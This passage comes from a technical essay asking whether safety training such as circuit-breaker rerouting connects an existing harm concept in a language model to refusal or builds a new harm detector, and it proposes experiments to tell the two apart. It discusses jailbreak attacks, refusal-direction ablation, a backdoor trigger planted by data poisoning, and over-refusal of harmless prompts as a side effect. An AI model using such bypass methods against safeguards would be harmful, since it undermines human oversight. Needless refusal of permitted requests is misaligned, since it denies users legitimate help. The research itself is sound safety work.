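Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They compared these models with the base versions, so the differences include the effects of all post-training. The experiments with the artificial language isolate the effects of safety training better, but a real language model learns much more about harm from its pretraining text.

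### Changes in how models produce harmful text

Training can also change how a model produces harmful answers, without necessarily changing how it detects harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* investigates this by deleting weights. The researchers collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight $W$ the score

$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

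where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model finds the harmful answers likely. Setting $W$ to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly $-I(W)$, so a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce harmful answers. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, but kept those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Deleting them made harmful answers much rarer under eight kinds of jailbreak and left most general abilities intact. The models could still refuse, tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and explain why a request was harmful. However, they had become so ready to refuse that the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of an answer to get these classifications and explanations.

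Deleting weights doesn't train a model to recognise anything, so here a model became resistant to attacks without acquiring a new harm detector. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which resembles the results of rerouting.

After the deletion, a model would again refuse, even when the attacker had written the start of a harmful answer. This is some of the better evidence that the model already recognized harmful requests. Some of the deleted weights apparently suppressed refusal, so the information that produced these refusals was probably available earlier, while the model was complying. However, the models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, so part of the effect may have been general caution.

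This evidence may not apply to Mistral. The researchers disabled refusal in a Mistral-7B-Instruct model, which they describe as having no explicit alignment training. They could not then reduce its harmful answers without a comparable loss of ordinary abilities. Rerouting still worked on Mistral, so rerouting probably does not depend on a separate mechanism for harmful answers already existing in the model.

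In Olmo 3 7B, the mechanism for generating harmful text became easier to separate as training went on. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, most of the separation depended on refusal and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, they could impair the production of harmful answers itself. Ordinary alignment training therefore seems to reorganise how a model generates harmful text. This differs from building a harm detector, because the weights that mattered for generating harmful answers overlapped very little with those that mattered for detecting harm.

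Deleting weights identified from one kind of harmful answer also reduced other kinds. For example, removing the weights identified from answers about malware made hate speech much rarer. Zou and colleagues found that training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less well to other kinds of harm than training on a broad one, so if Llama-3 has the same shared mechanism, rerouting does not seem to affect it reliably.

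The deletions did not remove the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the ability, though some of the answers only looked like harmful instructions and contained nothing usable.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder compares two models more broadly, by learning one dictionary of features for both. Each feature $j$ has a strength $f_j(x)$ on a text $x$, and this strength is zero for most features. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder reconstructs the two models' activations as

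$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

The strengths are common to both models, but each model has its own vector $d_j$ for each feature. Researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right).$$

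If the lengths are equal, the score is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the base model's vector has length zero, the score is 1 and the feature appears to be new. In practice, researchers call a feature chat-only if its score is above 0.9.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. It found that most of the chat-only features in a standard crosscoder were not really specific to the chat model, and identified two causes, both resulting from a penalty on the lengths of the vectors.

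The penalty can shrink a weak feature's length to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder sets its length $d$ to minimise $(c - d)^2 + d$. The best length is $c - 0.5$, or zero if $c$ is below 0.5. If the true contribution is 4 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the lengths are 3.5 and 0, and the feature appears to be chat-only. A harm signal that training had amplified tenfold would therefore look new.

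The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that respond to the same text. The total penalty is $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ for either the one shared feature or the two separate ones, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors point in the same direction.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that has no length penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed the check.

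These features also affected the chat model's output. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from its usual ones. For the opening tokens of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the features they selected closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

Several features related to refusal remained after the correction. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to unethical content based on stereotypes, such as a statement of dislike for the French, but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Gemma's chat training apparently produced several triggers for different kinds of harm. This fits the view that training created a set of detectors slightly better than the view that it connected one general concept of harm to refusal.

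But even a feature that passes the check may depend on a concept the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now responds to different text. About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to formatting tokens, and Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens. A base model is unlikely to represent harm there. If chat training copied an existing harm signal to those tokens, the crosscoder could label the copy as new, even though the training had only connected the old signal to refusal.

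Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model to try to find differences more reliably. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Their method found more of these exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false positives too. They consider this acceptable in safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than a false alarm. But when the question is whether training created a harm detector, wrongly labelling a feature as new is the more serious mistake.

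Jiralerspong and Bricken also use a method that doesn't rely on the crosscoder to check whether a feature is exclusive to one model. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the feature, and steer each model with its own version. If the effects are similar, the feature is not exclusive.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train a crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, which makes it more sensitive to small changes. On their score, 0.5 means that a feature is equally present in both models. When they compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features reserved for differences all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

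Kassem and colleagues then applied it to ten narrowly fine-tuned models, such as models trained on bad medical advice, and steered the earlier version of each model along the features that had changed. For the models trained on harmful advice, steering along one of these features made the earlier version give harmful advice too, and steering along another made it refuse even harmless requests. They interpret the harmful advice as a capability that was already present but normally inactive. The refusals are less surprising, because the earlier versions were instruct models.

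One of the ten models had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers. Steering the version from before this training made it talk more about animals in general but did not produce a clear preference for cats. Similarly, if rerouting had assembled a harm detector, steering the original model along the detector's direction might make it more cautious about a topic without making it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on that topic.

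## Whether a little training can build a new detector

The argument that rerouting revealed an existing concept of harm depends heavily on how little training it took. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the concept already existed was 89% if light training would build a broad detector one time in ten, and 57% if it would do so six times in ten. Evidence about what small amounts of training can do should narrow that range.

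### The size of the training

Each rerouting run by Zou and colleagues used 2,400 examples over 150 steps. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each unit of adapter rank adds about 1.7 million trainable weights across the 21 layers that have adapters. At a rank of 16, the adapters would have about 27.5 million weights, a little under 0.4% of the number in Mistral-7B.

Latent adversarial training takes longer. All of the training runs by Sheshadri and colleagues finished within 12 hours, most of them on a single graphics processor. To remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they trained for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each, or 16,384 examples in total. One of their methods for making a model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge used adapters of rank 64.

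A harm detector may require only a small change to the model, so these runs could build one even though they are tiny next to pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens but has to teach a model everything. In the earlier toy model, the unit that combined a dangerous topic with hostile intent needed only two weights and an offset. Adapters with 27.5 million trainable parameters have plenty of room for changes of that size.

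The labels set a tighter limit. Rerouting sorts text into two sets, and a two-way label carries at most one bit on average. The model therefore gets at most roughly 2,400 bits of human judgment about what counts as harmful, or 0.00009 bits per trainable number. Whether that is enough to define a harm detector depends on what the model can already do.

### Measuring what training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure meant to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. It applies when a model is trained to predict a label for each example. The loss on an example is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the right label. The loss is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and about 0.1 bits when $p$ is 93%.

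To calculate excess description length (EDL), record the loss $\ell_i$ on each example just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big).$$

The name EDL comes from data compression. A sender could transmit the labels to someone who has the same prompts and starting model, and who trains their copy in the same way as each label arrives. The losses would add up to the length of the message. EDL is how much shorter the message would be if both people started with the finished model, which has learned to predict the labels better.

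Suppose a model's losses on three examples are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1. Those losses exceed the final loss by 0.9, 0.2 and 0 bits, which add up to an EDL of 1.1 bits. Suppose another model's loss falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 over 200 examples. It averages 0.45 bits above the final loss, so the EDL is about 90 bits. Both models start by guessing and finish equally accurate, so comparing their scores before and after training would not distinguish them.

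The amount of data also matters. The next table shows what happens if each model trains for longer or stops early, again with the test loss equal to the last training loss:

| | Examples | Total EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 3 | 1.1 bits | 0.37 |
| Fast learner | 200 | 1.1 bits | 0.006 |
| Steady learner | 100 | 22.5 bits | 0.23 |
| Steady learner | 200 | 90 bits | 0.45 |

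Donoway and colleagues expect a fall, like the one in the last column, when training elicits an existing ability, and an initial rise when it teaches a new one.

Several toy models illustrate how the measure, EDL, behaves. If the labels are random, EDL is zero on average. Encoding a random yes-or-no label takes 1 bit before training, and encoding a new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, even if the model has memorised every label it saw. What a model learns in training therefore counts towards EDL only if it helps with new examples.

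Another toy model separates learning an answer's format from learning to solve the problem. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" quickly learns the first three words, which lowers the loss before it has learned any arithmetic. Similarly, a model can learn to begin with "I'm sorry" long before it learns when to refuse, so the loss on a whole refusal reflects both the wording and the decision to refuse. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

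Companion experiments tested these ideas on models with up to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the ability, and at first rose when it did not. Shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero. When the researchers taught some models multiplication beforehand, a task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is the best test of the measure because the researchers knew what the models had learned.

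The experiments also give a rough idea of when an adapter is too small. Adapters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable number for existing abilities, and above 1 bit for new ones. Rerouting's labels provide about a hundredth of the lowest of these figures. If the thresholds for arithmetic are any guide, the adapters were not too small to learn a new harm detector.

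### Why assembly can look like elicitation

A single example can sometimes determine which rule a model should follow. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them would label a certain request harmful. If the request is labeled harmful, the learner knows that rule is right. The learner had given that label a probability of 1/1,024, so the label carries 10 bits of information. If each example instead ruled out half of the remaining rules, the learner would need ten examples. Donoway and colleagues state that a yes-or-no label can contribute at most 1 bit, which is true on average over the labels the learner expects, though a surprising label can contribute more.

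In this toy model, a few examples can bring out an existing ability because the pretrained model has a short list of rules it might apply, and the examples show which one the task requires. However, a rule can be on the list even if the model wasn't already applying it.

A model might track 1,000 features of a request but have no detector for any combination of them. A new detector could require two of these features at once, such as a dangerous topic and hostile intent. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits. If each of 50 kinds of harm needed its own pair, specifying all 50 would take about 950 bits, well under the 2,400 bits that the labels used in rerouting can supply. Gradient descent doesn't search through the pairs this efficiently, so real training would probably need more data. Even so, building a detector from existing features may take little more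 information than connecting one that already exists.

A low EDL would therefore be good evidence against a detector built from scratch, but it would do little to distinguish coupling from assembly. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not how a model represents anything. Models with similar EDLs may work quite differently inside. The measure also depends on the training procedure. With a very low learning rate, the first model's steep drop in loss could become a slow decline like the second model's, even though the model and the task were the same.

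EDL is undefined for the rerouting run because the rerouting loss compares activations and doesn't involve the probability of any label. The LAT loss includes the probability of a refusal, but LAT's perturbations change as the model changes, whereas the theory assumes examples from a fixed distribution. Researchers would have to use a substitute task, such as training the original model to say in one word whether a text came from the circuit breaker set or the retain set. That would measure how easily the model can learn the distinction, but the model might have learned it in another way during rerouting.

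### New triggers from little data

Light training can build a detector that a model did not already have. In data poisoning experiments, researchers have taught models to react to an arbitrary new trigger, such as a meaningless string of characters, by adding a few hundred documents to a much larger training set. The trigger had no earlier connection to the chosen behaviour, so training must have created the detector.

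Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to five models that other researchers had given triggers of this kind through reinforcement learning. Before LAT, each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained its keyword, such as "SpyL4bb". The LAT training did not use the keywords, but it still made the model resist "SpyL4bb". With that keyword in the prompt, a reward model's score for harmlessness rose from −7.0 to 2.8, compared with −1.3 after the same preference training without perturbations. The model can hardly have had a prior concept of "SpyL4bb" as an attack. More likely, LAT made its refusals depend less on whatever the keyword had disabled.

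A fixed string is much easier to detect than harm because the same tokens appear every time, so the model can match them exactly. A harm detector has to respond to both a threatening letter and a recipe for poison, which may share no important words, while ignoring a miner's question about storing explosives. Learning a string from a few hundred documents is therefore weak evidence that 2,400 examples could teach a model about harm from scratch.

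But a model might learn a broad category piece by piece. Another of the toy models by Donoway and colleagues concerns a task with $n$ equally common concepts, where the learner has to see each one at least once. On average, this takes

$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

random examples. If half of rerouting's 2,400 examples were harmful, they would be enough to cover about 200 equally common kinds of harm. The model would still have to generalise from a few examples of each kind, and for that it would need features that already group similar requests together. This fits the earlier results for Llama, where rerouting on cybercrime alone gave little protection against anything else.

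#### Whether post-training can only sharpen a model

The premise also has a theoretical argument in its favour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the ideal result of training a model on rewards as a "tilt" of the original model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ controls how close the new model must stay to the old one. An answer that starts at zero probability stays there, so on this account training only makes some existing answers more common. Bhalla and colleagues add that if a trait is too rare after supervised fine-tuning, later reward training almost certainly can't instil it without harming other abilities.

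This restricts the answers a model can give, but not the reasons for which it gives them. Suppose a model refuses both the miners' question and the bomb request 10% of the time. Training then rewards refusal on the bomb request only, and the exponential factor there is 81. The refusal rate for that request becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 81}{0.1 \times 81 + 0.9} = 90\%,$$

while the rate for the miners' question stays at 10%. Refusal was already among the possible answers to both, but the original model refused them equally often and the new one distinguishes them. The formula describes the ideal output and leaves open how a network would produce it, so it is compatible with building a new detector.

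Bhalla and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to show new traits, such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness. They altered the responses to 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model on preference data in which 5% of the pairs were altered. The model did not show some of these traits beforehand. However, the experiment measured a general manner of writing, which the model could adopt for every prompt without distinguishing one kind of prompt from another.

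#### Refusing harmless chemistry

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides a closer comparison with harm. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model on them until it refused at least 60% of the time. Ablating a single direction reduced these new refusals, much as it does with ordinary ones.

The model was willing to answer these questions before the training, so it would be odd to conclude that the training revealed it had considered them harmful all along. It probably already represented their topic, and the training may have connected that representation to refusal. The refusal rate can't establish this, because the model may also have memorised the questions or become more likely to refuse in general. But if the model was responding to the topic, 40 prompts were enough to make a representation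 of harmless material trigger refusal.

Rerouting could do something similar with separate signals for explosives, malware and fraud. To handle hard negatives, it would also need to combine the topic with the intent or the kind of help requested. Jain and colleagues' small transformers apparently learned such a combination during safety training, but in an artificial language much simpler than English.

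These examples help estimate the probability left open earlier. One in ten may even be too high for the chance that 2,400 training examples would build a broad harm detector without useful features from pretraining, but it seems much too low for the chance that they would assemble one from existing features. The small training set is therefore strong evidence against a detector built from scratch, but only weak evidence against one assembled from existing features.

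### Training new ways to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to make a model learn new refusal mechanisms by removing the ones it already had. Many attacks weaken the same refusal direction, so the researchers wanted the model to have several directions that could each cause refusal. An attacker would then have to suppress all of them.

Their training runs for up to ten rounds. Each round first searches for a direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when ablated. It then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts even with this direction and all the earlier ones ablated at every layer and token. The 5,000 harmful prompts come from Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker data. The training also includes 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts from XSTest, on which the model has to stay close to its original behaviour.

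On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 10.9% to 0.5%. Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions from the training. Adding any one of five of them cut the model's compliance with harmless prompts to below 80%, and three of those five cut it to below 10%. Ablating all ten at once raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a control version, where each round ablated only the newest direction, the same test raised it to 97%. So repeated ablation made the model learn ways of refusing that didn't depend on the old directions.

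It is less clear that the model found new ways of detecting harm, because the search selected directions for their effect on refusal. A harm signal could have survived the ablations, as it did in the models without refusal that Llorente-Saguer tested. That same signal could then feed each new route to refusal. The first direction in each search started from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the ablations may also have removed some information about harm, but probably not all of it.

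The attacks' effects on the directions give a little evidence for new detection. AutoDAN and PAIR, two attacks that rewrite or disguise the prompt, reduced activity by 53% to 58% along the first two directions and by 25% to 45% along the next three. If all five directions responded in proportion to one harm signal, and the attacks weakened only that signal, activity along all five should have fallen by the same percentage. The later directions may respond to evidence that the earlier ones don't. Alternatively, the attacks may leave the harm signal intact and interfere with the older routes further along.

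The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts, with or without an attack. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds encourage mechanisms that a search for linear directions can't find. This could also explain why the model kept refusing when they ablated all ten. The mechanism that mainly produced those refusals might be a new harm detector or another route from the old signal to refusal, and the directions they found can't show which.

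The trained Llama-3 refused few harmless prompts, which slightly favors the explanation that training used a harm signal the model already had. It complied with 92% of a separate set of 50 XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, compared with 98% before training and 60% for the LAT version in the same tests. A crude new detector would probably have made it refuse more of them. However, the training included other XSTest prompts, so the model could also have learned from those to tell alarming but harmless prompts from harmful ones.

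The experiment also tells us little about what light training can do. Each round processes about 10,000 examples, so ten rounds process about 100,000, or about 40 times as many as rerouting used. Low-rank adapters worked about as well as training all the weights, which is further evidence that adapter size isn't the main obstacle, but these adapters had a rank of 128 and were trained for much longer.

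### How training shapes the refusal direction

Several results suggest that the refusal direction varies with the details of the training. If training only connected a fixed harm signal to refusal, one might expect the direction to stay much the same. However, the differences may arise after the model has detected harm.

Labunets traces part of the refusal direction to the first word of the refusals used in training. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss on that word is

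$$g = Wp - w_r,$$

where $w_r$ is the vector the model uses to predict the word $r$, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", prompts about bombs, fraud and harassment all push the activations towards the same vector. The result could look like one general concept of harm, even if the prompts have little in common except the word that begins the answer.

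To test this, Labunets varied the refusals while keeping the chemistry questions the same, and measured stable rank. Stable rank is close to 1 when the activations differ mainly along one direction and higher when the differences spread over several. For the first words of the refusals alone, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the model's activations and made its refusals harder to remove by ablating one direction. Since the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how the model arrives at a refusal. It is not evidence that the model learned to detect anything different in the questions.

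*Beyond Shallow Alignment* varied the training method instead. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* started from the base versions of three models and used closely matched safety data with three methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on replies. Another added written reasoning before each safety decision, and the third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer one reply over another. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The behaviour of Gemma-2-9B also differed a great deal:

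| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |

The differences in the last column are hard to explain if each method connected the same harm signal to refusal with the same strength. A model that refuses 36.0% of alarming but harmless prompts must respond to something broader than a model that refuses 0.8%. The methods may have built different detectors from similar data, or connected different existing signals to refusal. A model that reasons can also work out whether a request is harmful while it writes, even if its activations on the prompt contained no such judgment.

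*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and found that nearly all the trained models' refusals responded to changes at the very first layer. The paper suggests that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm there. That seems a strong conclusion, because activations at the first layer still mostly represent individual words. Swapping them could affect refusal simply by changing the words that later layers receive.

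There is also evidence that later training preserves an existing refusal direction. Labunets compared OLMo 2 releases from successive stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction, which stayed closely aligned with the finished model's direction through preference training and reinforcement learning. LAT seems to have preserved the direction in Llama-2 too, since Abbas and colleagues found that ablating the trained model's refusal direction also removed refusals from the original model. Two small models can't establish that most training methods preserve the direction.

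The two sets of results may differ because training started from different kinds of models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* applied each method to a base model, which had no strong refusal mechanism to reuse. The later stages of OLMo's training, like LAT on Llama-2, started with a model that already refused harmful requests. Reusing an existing refusal mechanism may be easier than building a new one, unless something blocks the existing one, as in Coalson and Hong's experiment.

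Even if training left the refusal direction completely unchanged, it could have built a new harm detector that feeds into that direction. The chemistry-trained model might work this way, with a new detector triggering much the same refusal mechanism as before. The refusal direction may not be involved at all in the rerouted Mistral, which often produces meaningless text instead of refusing.

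## Experiments that could separate the two accounts

Coupling and assembly are hard to tell apart because a linear probe or a short training run can combine signals that the model had kept separate. A better experiment would look for the combined signal itself. In the earlier toy model, this is the unit $h$, which responds only when its two ingredients, a dangerous topic ($c$) and a hostile intent ($i$), occur together. Before the internals-based training, the model has the combined signal under coupling, has only the ingredients under assembly, and lacks at least one ingredient if training builds a new detector.

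The three accounts predict different results in six experiments. The first row refers to exclusive-or prompts, such as the earlier ones about smoke alarms and gas burners, where no weighted sum of separate signals can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Experiment | Coupling | Assembly | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the trained model's errors with those of a probe on the original model | Many shared errors, and the probe works on exclusive-or prompts | Many shared errors, but the probe fails on exclusive-or prompts | Few shared errors beyond those due to difficulty |
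| Erase harm signals and count the extra examples needed | More examples after erasing the ingredients or the combined signal | More examples only after erasing the ingredients | Little change in either case |
| Train on a harmless topic and on an arbitrary rule | Harm is about as easy as the topic | Harm is about as hard as the arbitrary rule | Harm is harder than both |
| Pretrain with and without text that teaches harm | The model without it needs many more examples | Little difference if both models have the ingredients | Little difference even without the ingredients |
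| Repeat the training at successive checkpoints | Harm becomes easier when the combined signal appears | Harm becomes easier as the ingredients appear | Harm becomes easier only as fast as other rules |
| Put the original model's early activations into the trained model | It still stops, and the combined signal alone can make it stop | It still stops, but the combined signal has no effect | It stops only if many adapted layers remain |

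Every comparison needs hard negatives and equal false alarm rates.

### Comparing errors

Researchers would fit a harm probe to the original model's activations and freeze it before safety training starts. They would choose the layer without looking at the test prompts, as Tsatsos did, so they couldn't pick the layer that happened to match the trained model best. They would then collect harmful prompts that the original model answers, and record which ones the probe misses and which the trained model still answers.

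Suppose there are 400 such prompts. The probe misses 80, and the trained model fails on 60. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the number of prompts with both would be about

$$400 \times \frac{80}{400} \times \frac{60}{400} = 12.$$

Suppose the actual number is 48. The standard deviation of the chance overlap is about 3, so this is far too many to be due to chance. It suggests that the probe and the trained model share a source of information.

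But some prompts may be difficult for any detector. Suppose 100 of the 400 are subtle and 300 are blatant. The probe misses 72 subtle prompts and 8 blatant ones, and the trained model fails on 56 subtle prompts and 4 blatant ones. Even if the errors are unrelated within each group, the expected overlap is 72 × 56 / 100 + 8 × 4 / 300, or about 40, so difficulty would account for most of the overlap of 48.

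A probe on an unrelated model can measure this. Researchers would fit it with the same labels and set its threshold so that it also misses 80 prompts. If it shares 46 errors with the trained model, the original model's 48 shared errors are unremarkable. If it shares only 25, the original model's signals probably matter.

A stricter check uses only the 320 prompts that the unrelated probe gets right. In the second case, the trained model fails on 35 of these. If the original model's probe misses 40 of the 320, the overlap expected by chance is about 4. An overlap of 26 would be hard to explain by some prompts being harder in general. The unrelated probe also controls for quirks of the training data, such as a link between short prompts and harm, because it is trained on the same examples.

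This control may be too strict. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so two models could have the same flawed concept of harm. Researchers using the unrelated probe would then mistake real evidence for coupling for an effect of difficulty.

A large overlap, like the shared blind spots discussed earlier, would be strong evidence against a detector built from scratch but not against assembly. Exclusive-or prompts can help test for assembly. If training assembles the detector, a linear probe on the original model should do no better than chance on these prompts, even if the trained model gets them right.

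Parts of this experiment have been done. Tsatsos froze probes and applied them to later versions of the same models, but compared only AUCs, and two detectors with the same AUC can miss different prompts. The five conversations that defeated both versions of Llama are closer to a comparison of errors, but five is too few, and the comparison did not include an unrelated probe.

### Erasing the harm signal

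If training relies on an existing harm signal, removing that signal should make the training harder. Researchers could test this by measuring how many examples a model needs to reach a fixed attack success rate, say 10%, with and without the signal.

The usual way of erasing a signal, ablating the difference between the harmful and harmless means, would remove too much. In the toy model with only $c$ and $i$, that difference points along (1, 1), so ablating it moves the bomb request from (1, 1) to (0, 0), where the bread recipe already was. The model's representations no longer distinguish the two requests, even though it had never computed harm. Training would then need more data under both coupling and assembly.

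A narrower erasure would remove only the combined signal. Researchers could write prompts in sets of four, with and without a dangerous topic and with and without hostile intent, and average the activations for each kind. The sum that picked out $h$ earlier then gives a direction,

$$v = \bar{x}_{11} - \bar{x}_{10} - \bar{x}_{01} + \bar{x}_{00},$$

where the first subscript marks the topic and the second the intent. If the model keeps $h$ in a third entry, the result is (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1). This direction contains $h$ and neither ingredient. If the model has only $c$ and $i$, the result is zero and there is nothing to erase.

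Comparing the two erasures would separate the accounts. Under coupling, each erasure should increase the number of examples needed. Under assembly, only the broad one should, because the narrow one leaves intact the components that training assembles. If training builds a detector from scratch, neither erasure should change that number much.

The erasure has to continue throughout training, or the model could restore the old signal in the first few steps. The erased directions should also stay fixed, unlike those in ReFAT, or the erasure could remove a new signal along with the old one.

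The main confound is incomplete erasure, since a model may hold several copies of the signal. Erasure may also damage unrelated processing, so researchers should compare it with an equally large erasure that has nothing to do with harm. They should also calculate $v$ for arbitrary pairs of features, because some combined signals arise by accident, and the combined signal for harm should be clearly larger than those.

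The difference may be small even if the coupling account is correct. A model that loses its combined signal could build another from the same components, and by the earlier estimate this might take little information. The experiment would therefore need repeated runs with different random seeds.

ReFAT and the repeated ablations by Coalson and Hong come closest to this experiment, but neither isolated the combined signal, so their results don't show whether training needed it.

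### Training on medicine and on an arbitrary rule

Rerouting could also run on categories that have nothing to do with harm. Two of them would be especially useful as reference points.

The first is a natural topic such as medicine. A language model almost certainly represents this topic already but would not normally stop when the topic comes up, so training only has to connect the existing representation to stopping.

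The second is an arbitrary rule that combines two familiar features, such as text that is about birds and also compares two things. Other writing about birds and other comparisons would go into the retain set. Representing birds and representing comparisons are both useful in pretraining, but computing this combination is hardly useful, so the later training would have to build it.

Suppose a model needs 300 examples for medicine and 1,500 for bird comparisons. If it needs 350 for harm, coupling is the better explanation. If it needs 1,400, assembly is the better explanation. Needing 5,000 would suggest that the model lacked some of the ingredients. A run with random labels would show how much of the apparent success is memorisation, because Donoway and colleagues' excess description length should be close to zero in that run.

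These comparisons are fair only if the categories are equally easy to recognise from words alone. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, while harm covers many subjects. Researchers could choose examples that a word-only classifier labels about equally well in each category. Harm may still be a broader category than birds, and if so, a combination of several arbitrary rules would be a better comparison than a single rule.

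Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a method called RMU to make models of up to 1.8 billion parameters substantially worse at predicting medical text. RMU moves activations on unwanted text towards a random vector and tries to preserve activations on other text, much like the random-vector version of rerouting that Zou and colleagues tested. Further training on medical text quickly reversed the effect. The largest model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than a model whose pretraining had excluded medical tokens.

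As with Llama-2 and Harry Potter, the training suppressed a category just because researchers had chosen it. But medicine is a topic, and the medical papers were easy to distinguish from the Project Gutenberg books. The experiment doesn't show whether the same method would work for a combination like bird comparisons.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used pruning to separate harmful answers from the model's other abilities, but could not do the same for factual knowledge, which it tested as a control. Harm therefore differs from another category under at least one method, but the difference is in how models produce harmful text, not how they detect it.

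### Pretraining with and without text that teaches harm

The most direct way to control what a model already knows is to control its pretraining. Researchers would train two models on nearly the same text, but leave out of one corpus the passages that teach what is harmful, such as laws, safety warnings, content rules, moral arguments and refusals. Both corpora would keep ordinary writing about explosives, money and anger, so that both models could learn the concepts a harm detector could be built from. Researchers would then apply the same rerouting training to both models, using the same examples.

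Under coupling, the model that never learned about harm should need many more examples or end up with a narrower defence, while under assembly the two models should do about equally well. If training builds the whole detector, they should still do equally well when the filter also removes most text about dangerous topics and hostile intent.

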